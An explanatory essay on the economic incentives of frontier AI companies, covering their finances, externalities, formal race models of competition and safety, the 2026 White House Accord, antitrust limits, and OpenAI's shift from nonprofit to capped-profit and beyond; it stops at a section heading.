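# The incentives of frontier AI companies and the public interest

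## What frontier AI companies need and whom they affect

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few, because the work takes so much compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run the models. The labs sell their models to businesses and the public, and they compete for customers, investors, staff and chips. Their decisions also affect people who buy nothing from them, such as those who live near a power plant that supplies a data center, or the target of a photograph faked with AI. How much weight a lab gives those people's interests depends partly on its managers' intentions and partly on what it can afford, which depends on where its money comes from.

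### The labs and their money

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, covers the five largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI is the part of SpaceX that used to be xAI, Elon Musk's separate company.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no parent company to cover their losses, so both depend on sales and investors. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's pursuit of a mass audience, through free access and advertising, with Anthropic's focus on business customers and its decision not to carry ads. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and had $131 billion on hand.

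The other three belong to larger companies. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can use it to fund their labs, while xAI draws on SpaceX's finances. These labs face investors only indirectly, since anyone who buys SpaceX shares, as Axios points out, is mainly buying a space company. But the labs at Google and Meta compete for chips with their companies' other uses, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has to account for this split in its estimates.

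Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run the models. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. Alibaba and ByteDance are internet companies with other large businesses. DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund and was preparing a stock market listing by September 2026, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Z.ai and MiniMax had already gone public that January. The Chinese government has also helped. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes its role in the success of open-weight models as substantial but not the only cause. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI buildout at 15 to 20% of US investment. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, six Chinese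 firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Most revenue figures for these companies are annualized, meaning they scale up revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year. When a company is growing fast, the annualized figure is much larger than the year's actual sales. OpenAI ended 2025 at an annualized rate of more than $20 billion, but its revenue for the year was about $13.1 billion, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026).

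A second difficulty is that the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. Because of this difference, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic had reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*. So OpenAI looks well behind Anthropic by its own method but slightly ahead by Anthropic's.

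### From chips to income and back

A lab first needs to get compute. Some labs own few chips and rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies. Researchers use the chips for experiments and then for training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its answers. Some of this work is capability research, which aims to make models more powerful, and some is safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Both need the same chips and many of the same people. Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute, and the amount grows with use.

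The lab then earns money from the model. Individuals pay for subscriptions, businesses pay to connect the model to their own software, and advertisers pay to reach people who use it for free. The lab spends this income, along with more money from investors, on the next model, which usually costs more. The cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

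Anthropic's 2025 figures, which Epoch AI pieced together from press reports, show how the loop works. Revenue was about $4.5 billion. Inference cost $2.7 billion, leaving $1.8 billion. Compute for research and training cost $4.1 billion, and staff and everything else cost another $2.9 billion, so investors had to cover a gap of about $5.2 billion. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that such losses are misleading, because each model earns back its own development cost and the company loses money only because it is spending more on the next one. Sevilla and colleagues doubt that this was true of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's finances have since changed. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023, but its revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion and it reported an adjusted operating profit.

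Four pressures act on this loop, and they act at different points.

Competition is strongest in sales, because customers can switch. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July six of the top ten models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, came from Chinese companies, whose prices are far lower. A company that publishes its model's weights also faces competition from others selling access to the same model. The journalist 张 reports in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* that Z.ai put a model on OpenRouter at half price in August 2026 and published the weights at the same time. A day later, 12 other companies were selling access to it. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on the site had fallen from 88% to 22%.

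Frontier AI companies need investors when their income doesn't cover the cost of the next model. Early investors often accept losses for the sake of growth. The ride-hailing company Uber, for example, lost money for 14 years before its first profitable year. Stock market shareholders tend to be less patient, and Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that they will demand rising earnings and wider margins from AI companies. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus, the S-1, describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one in October 2026.

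Frontier AI companies first need computing power and electricity, and both are scarce. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the biggest cloud companies' AI spending would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, and even that would be too little to meet demand. During a shortage, chips used for safety tests could otherwise serve paying customers or train the next model. A lab waiting for electricity also has a reason to prefer whichever source it can switch on soonest, whether or not it is clean.

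Companies have limited time to earn money from a model because the technology changes quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for about four months, and Google had arguably overtaken it within three. If a lab delays a model by a month for extra testing and its rivals' release dates stay the same, it loses a month of the model's best selling time. That month is a quarter of the total for a model that would have led the market for four months, but about 2% for one that would have led for four years.

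### Costs that fall on other people

All of this concerns money that enters a lab's accounts, but much of the harm that AI might do would not appear there. In an invented example, a lab can run a safety test that costs it 10 units of money and prevents an expected 100 units of harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Only 5 of those 100 units would fall on the lab itself, through losses such as reduced sales or a court award.

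The test saves 100 and costs 10, a net gain of 90 for everyone taken together, but the lab itself loses 5. A lab that looks only at its own accounts will skip the test, even if its managers are not reckless. The remaining 95 is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. When companies and customers act sensibly on the prices they face, but externalities make the result worse for everyone taken together, economists call this a market failure.

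A lab may bear only a small share of the harm when that harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and Bengio and colleagues point out that companies then have less reason to invest in safety. A diffuse harm affects many people slightly, so hardly any of them find it worth suing. A delayed harm arrives after the managers who saved money on the test have moved to other jobs. If nobody can trace a harm to its source, nobody can make the company responsible pay for it. If the victims could in principle recover 50 of the 100 in court, but only one in ten could prove which model caused the harm, the lab would again expect to pay 5. This is hard to prove in practice because a model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the person who used it may all have contributed. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images that someone makes with AI without the subject's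 consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm but had no part in the sale.

Competition raises the cost of testing to the lab. If the test also delays a release and so shifts 20 in profits to a rival, its cost to the lab rises from 10 to 30. The extra 20 is not a loss to society, because the rival gains it. Economists have built formal models of what happens when every lab reasons this way.

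Here, "public interest" means the interests of people affected by a lab who are neither its investors nor its paying customers, plus any interests of paying customers that the price does not reflect. The first group includes nearly all ChatGPT users, since only about 5% of its roughly 900 million weekly users paid for it in 2025. The second part covers cases such as a subscriber who enjoys a product that is bad for her.

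The public interest does not always favor holding back, because prices can leave out benefits as well as harms. 张 reports an estimate that only about 8% of what customers spend on using DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. Other companies collect the rest, and their customers get a capable model cheaply. A full accounting has to include the people who lose out when a lab delays a useful model.

### What pushes the other way

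In the example, the lab gains from running the test if it bears only slightly more than 10 of the 100. Several forces can raise its share, but they would have to raise it much further, to above 60, if the test cost 60.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims, is the most direct way to make companies bear the harm they cause. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* why it works imperfectly, partly because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the expected harm of 100 is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, and the lab has assets of 50, bankruptcy caps its loss at 50. Its expected loss is then only 5, so the test is again not worth running for the lab, even with a perfect court. The cap is far higher for Google than for a small start-up. Trout also argues that the market reinforces the law when a product hurts its buyers, because they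 can stop buying it. Outsiders can't do this, and he thinks discipline is weakest for catastrophes that strike them. His remedy is compulsory insurance, and he works for an AI insurance company, but the point about limited assets is standard in the economics of law.

Harming outsiders can damage a lab's reputation, which gives the lab a reason to prevent such harm. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to its investors. But one lab's accident can also damage the reputation of other labs. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. The lab at fault would bear only part of the damage, and other labs, including careful ones, would bear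 the rest.

Customers can push AI companies toward more safety or less. A business that hands its data and software to an AI model wants the model to be reliable. An Axios article called Anthropic's stance on safety its strongest selling point, but also its biggest constraint, because some customers want fewer limits.

Skilled staff are scarce, so a lab that wants to keep them has to care what they think of it. Staff are also part-owners. OpenAI awarded $6 billion in stock in 2025, when it had at most about 4,000 employees, an average of at least $1.5 million each. An employee with that much at stake may object to a risky release, but also has good reason to want the company to grow.

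A company can also become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and with the interests of the people it affects. The directors have wide discretion over how much weight to give each. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

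Regulation can require the test whatever the lab calculates. So far, laws have mostly required less. The European Union's AI Act includes duties on transparency, copyright and safety, and its accompanying code of practice covers risk assessment and incident reporting for the most advanced models. California's SB 53 requires companies to be open about their safety frameworks and to report incidents. Most other risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues reviewed it in February 2026, and they thought it was too early to say in detail how the new laws would change what companies do.

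## What economic models say about competition and safety

A lab considering a costly safety test has to guess whether its rivals will skip theirs, and they have to make the same guess about the lab. Economists study such situations as games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose.

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a race model that later work often returns to. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each lab has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The lab with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, every lab gets nothing.

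In one model, a lab's score is its capability minus its safety level, the lab with the higher score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Suppose two labs have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7, know each other's capabilities, and get nothing for coming second. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, the stronger lab wins by 0.5 to 0.2. But the weaker lab could overtake it by cutting its own safety below 0.2, so the stronger lab has to cut too. The same reasoning applies until the weaker lab's safety level is zero and its score is 0.7. The stronger lab can then stay ahead only with a safety level of about 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 70%. With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance would be 90%. Close races are more dangerous in this model because a lab with a smaller lead has to give up more safety to stay ahead.

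The model is very simple. Each lab decides once, without seeing what the others do, and there are no customers or investors.

### Why a firm might join a race it would rather not have

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that the model challenges the assumption, often made by economists, that competition serves the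 public.

When the market has more than a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As a hypothetical example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning then has an expected value of 60 minus 120, or −60, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if two firms are going ahead anyway, a third that stays out expects to lose 120, because the catastrophe would hit it too. It is better off joining, because a one-in-three chance of winning adds 20 and reduces its expected loss to 100.

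A central point of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is that if a disaster would hit all the racers alike, making it worse doesn't deter any of them, because each would suffer the same harm whether it or a rival caused the disaster.

However, the example assumes that the third firm doesn't change the chance of catastrophe by joining. If joining raises the chance from 40% to 50%, the firm expects to lose about 133 by doing so and should stay out. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much danger one more competitor adds. People who believe that AGI is coming anyway, and will be about as dangerous whoever builds it, will see little harm in joining, which makes the belief convenient for anyone who wants to start a lab.

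If one firm in this model credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita applies a similar argument to lobbying. A lab that asks for regulation may be acting in its own interest, because a rule that binds every lab eases the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

Limits on resources such as chips have less predictable effects. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has enough for both speed and safety.

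### How much faster competing labs go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates how much faster three labs would go if they competed than if they were under a common rule. The calculation covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its compute among customers ($i$), capability research ($x$) and safety research ($s$). The three shares sum to one:

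$$i + x + s = 1$$

At full speed, a lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan holds the safety share at 5%, so each lab decides only how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

A lab that puts less into research finishes the takeoff period later. If $T(x)$ is the time it takes in months at research share $x$, then

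$$2^{T(x)/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}} \times (2^{18/12} - 1)$$

The 0.5 and the 18 come from the full-speed case, in which the research share is 50% and takeoff takes 18 months. The square root is there because four times as much research compute only doubles the pace, and the powers of 2 because research capacity doubles every 12 months.

Halving the research share to 25% delays the lab's arrival from 18 months to 22.1. The full-speed term $2^{18/12}$ is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83. Multiplying this by 1.41, the square root of the ratio $0.5/x = 2$, gives 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. A quantity that doubles every 12 months takes 22.1 months to grow 3.59-fold. The square root alone would stretch 18 months to 25.5. The delay is shorter than that because compute keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

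Delay helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months with dangerous models in use. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only lengthen this exposure, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

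A lab's incentive to race can be measured by how much one more month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before the lab accepts it. (The reductions here are in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.) The lab needs a reduction of 0.25% to make up for receiving its income a month later, because later money is worth less. It needs another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%, to make up for a lower chance of winning commercial leadership. A year's head start over two level rivals raises that chance from a third to 55%. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total, so the reduction has to be three times as large, or about 8.3%.

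A common rule sets one research share for all three labs, so none of them loses its place by waiting, and it counts the losses of all three. A reduction of 0.25% is then enough. The outcomes are far apart:

| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
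| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The gap between 75% and 6% is hard to divide between the contest and the losses that each lab ignores, because the two forces multiply each other and the result depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

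One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule achieves. Rivals may even speed up in response to a little restraint if the prize is small compared with what a lab is worth without it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give a more hopeful picture of commitment.

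Open publication would work as well as a common rule if every lab shared all its findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The 75% is a judgment from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50% research share is also an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The model is therefore not evidence that labs race this hard. It shows how strong the contest would have to be for them to do so.

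If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest explains 44% of it on average. If the chance is below about 12%, labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are 5 to 10%, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. For example, if a full-speed takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18, a takeoff under a common rule still takes much longer, at 84 months.

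The model also leaves out what customers pay, so labs lose nothing by taking compute away from them. When four labs race, they use all their compute for research and safety and leave none for customers. A lab that depends on sales couldn't do that. The common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff. It ignores harm to everyone else and the benefits people would get from having better AI sooner, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for the public.

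### The White House Accord and the limits of antitrust law

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the US president. According to Gan, it asks each company to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended
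- have an internal team make sure that these controls work
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- have an independent board committee oversee the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

Auditing doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of that reduction by going faster. If every lab has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 54%, whereas a common rule with the same safety share would bring it down to 4%.

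The model can't represent every effect an audit might have. An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw might hold up a release, and a company that ignored the finding might lose customers or staff. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, which weakens that kind of pressure.

Labs could also agree on a common rule, but this might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers a pact to halt work on a type of model when tests reveal a dangerous capability. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but a court could readily see it as restricting output, a classic cartel offense. A federal statute protects some joint research by competitors but excludes agreements that restrict output.

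Most cooperation on safety might well survive an antitrust challenge in court, but uncertainty can be enough to deter companies. The two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead (2025) reports in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Anthropic had asked that year for guidance on what labs may do together. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly because of the antitrust risk. Felstead suggests that Congress could permit output restrictions for specific safety reasons and for a limited time, or that the agencies could issue new guidelines.

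Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between labs to slow down, because a cartel would also choose the pace that maximizes its members' joint payoff. Antitrust law bans agreements but leaves a lab free to slow down on its own, so it can explain why labs don't pause together but not why each of them keeps going.

### Where competition makes AI safer

In race models, labs give up safety to win. But safety can also be something that customers want and will pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore has a reason to invest in safety training, and lower accident costs also help it take business from the others.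 The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. Competition raises safety here for the same reason that it raises speed in a race, because part of each company's gain comes at a rival's expense.

The developer, by contrast, may spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps all the agencies, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and captures only part of the value. If a piece of safety work costs 10 and is worth 18 to the agencies together, a developer that captures half the value gets 9 and doesn't do the work. The agencies would be willing to pay 10 between them, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment. Stronger competition among the agencies can also lower total spending on safety, because it reduces the profits that safety protects.

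Minimum standards and fines raise safety spending in Tsoy's model, but they lower profits, and very strict standards could drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies avoid this but cost public money. The model covers the everyday failures that a paying business notices. It leaves out catastrophic risks and has only one developer, so it doesn't refute the race models.

Research on product safety in other industries has reached similar conclusions. According to Trout's review of this research, companies that sell close substitutes may compete for customers by making their products safer, and can even spend too much on safety. They tend to spend too little when buyers can't tell how safe a product is. More competition can also reduce safety research, because each company has fewer sales to spread the upfront cost over. When a product harms third parties, competition can push safety too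 low if rivals can easily benefit from a company's research, or if the company expects a better return on other investments.

The evidence on how competition affects outsiders is thin and mixed. Farber and Martin found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted them. Stronger evidence links financial trouble to poor safety. Studies that Trout cites found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low operating margins. One explanation is that a company already close to failing has less to lose from an accident. A lab's finances may therefore affect safety as much as the number of its rivals does.

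Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread good practices from one lab to another, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

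Amodei's account is plausible, because skilled staff are scarce and labs want to know why they lose them. But he is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and his recruitment example doesn't identify which practices spread this way. The mechanism should work best for practices that applicants care about and that rivals can copy without giving up much, which excludes slowing down. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also sees a tension in his strategy, which works better for the leading company even though being ahead speeds up the whole field.

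### Whether labs have to race

Some critics dispute the idea that labs have no choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that many students ask why anyone is still building AI once they grasp the argument that it could destroy humanity. The usual answer is that if we don't build it, someone else will.

AI development is often modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the racer too, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If these claims are right, racing isn't in the racer's own interest, and leaders who describe the race as unavoidable may be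 helping to cause it.

Formal models support part of this criticism. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses the exchange to introduce a model of two firms. If the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, the firms face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

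Firms that can see each other clearly stop before disaster, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice at once and prefer to stop too. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes. If each strongly suspects that the other is the kind that never stops, both always continue until disaster. Better information doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

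In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its newest models can build a lead before its rival responds. Fast progress in safety research helps, but it never completely rules out a race, even when it comes very close to the firms' top speed.

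The critics' case is strongest in this middle range, because leaders who keep insisting that their rivals will never stop make it reasonable for everyone to keep racing. But when risk is low, firms race whatever anyone says. In this model, "risk" means only risk to the firms' own profits, so a harm that falls almost entirely on outsiders counts as low risk, however severe it is.

### Concentrated power as the cause

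Other critics think the main problem is too little competition. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The supply chain also shows signs of concentration. Felstead points out that Taiwan's TSMC has a near-monopoly on making advanced chips and that the Dutch company ASML has one on an essential machine for making them. He adds that some dispute the concern about concentration.

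On this view, a company neglects the public because its customers have few alternatives, its neighbors have little bargaining power, and it has enough money to influence the rules. Large investors and suppliers of compute also have power over the labs, and they want a return on their spending whether or not a rival is close behind.

The models give this view some support. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a monopolist, with no rivals to beat to the prize, would go no further than competing firms and might stop earlier. But it would still weigh only the risk to its own profits, not the harm to outsiders. Even without a rival, a lab would skip a test that costs 10 if the test saved it only 5.

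Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer firms can improve welfare in some circumstances, while people who worry about concentrated power want to prevent consolidation. Both could be right, because fewer labs might lower the risk of a shared catastrophe but also leave customers with a worse deal.

### What real cases could show

If competition is the main reason labs take too little care, a lab would cut back on tests or safety research when a rival catches up, and a lab with a comfortable lead or a rich parent company would be more careful than one struggling to keep its position. If the main reason is that labs don't bear the harm they cause, their caution would depend more on who is harmed. They would fix problems that drive away paying customers and neglect those that hurt outsiders, even when no rival is close.

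A lab's lobbying can help show whether competition or power better explains its conduct. A lab that wants to be more careful but fears its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. If it opposes such a rule, competition alone is a poor explanation, unless the rule leaves out foreign rivals or is badly designed. The power explanation would also gain support if a company chose a harmful option while its competitors managed without it.

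The accounts also differ on what happens when one lab holds back at its own expense, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November 2026. Amodei's account implies that other labs will copy the practice, at least in part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect rivals who find the commitment credible to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat, but most of the danger remains. If rivals took the lost business and adopted the practice only when a law required it or when they gave up nothing by doing so, that would be evidence against Amodei's "race to the top".

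Testing the claim that labs use the race as an excuse requires knowing what a lab's managers believed about their rivals when they made a decision. If they expected a rival to release a model the following week, competition could explain why they shortened a test. Competition would be a weaker explanation if they knew the nearest rival was months behind, or if they kept to the same schedule after the rival slowed down.

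## OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit to a company with shareholders

OpenAI started as a charity that relied on donations, but it soon needed far more money for its plans than donors would give. It changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to raise capital, and both times investors gained a larger claim on its future profits.

### From donations to capped returns

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described OpenAI as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful new technology. Musk donated $38 million over several years and, like other donors, received no share of any profits.

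By 2017 the founders thought they needed billions of dollars but disagreed about how to raise the money. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), one dispute was over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of a new for-profit company. He left the board in February 2018.

In March 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company, and most of the nonprofit's staff moved to it. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

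The nonprofit kept control, and the 2019 rules put the mission first in every kind of decision. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter, a published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

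### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. If the same stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion, which would also go to the investor if there were no cap.

A hundredfold return was a realistic possibility for OpenAI's first investors. If they bought in when the company was worth $3 billion (an assumed figure), they would have reached the hundredfold cap at a valuation of $300 billion, ignoring the effect of new shares. OpenAI reached that valuation in the spring of 2025.

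Later investors negotiated their caps individually. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was then in "single digits". With an eightfold cap, for example, a $10 million investment stops paying the investor once it has returned $80 million, so the nonprofit had a much stronger claim on the returns from later investments than from earlier ones.

But the post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in a little under four years and is six times as high after ten. If the company grew more slowly than its caps, investors might never reach them, and there would be no excess to go to the nonprofit.

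### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called that sum petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need. By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion. In return it got access to OpenAI's technology and, as The Decoder reports, a claim to roughly 49% of the profits. The nonprofit still controlled the company.

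In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive. He was back within days, and two of the directors involved, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers later pointed to Microsoft's part in Altman's return. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, which is a reason not to read too much into the powers the nonprofit kept in 2025.

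### The conditions investors attached

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that these investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, set a tighter deadline. According to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank would arrange up to $40 billion, of which other investors might supply $10 billion. The first $10 billion would arrive in April 2025. The second payment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalized its "economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (or early 2026 in some circumstances), and $10 billion if it did not. An economic waterfall is the order in which profits go to those with a claim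 on them, and OpenAI's included the caps.

Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, half the total. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI could have looked for other investors to fill the gap, but it would have been doing so just after its largest backer had cut its commitment.

OpenAI met the condition in October. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). With the caps gone, SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion. It borrowed the first $10 billion, as its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows.

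### What changed hands in October 2025

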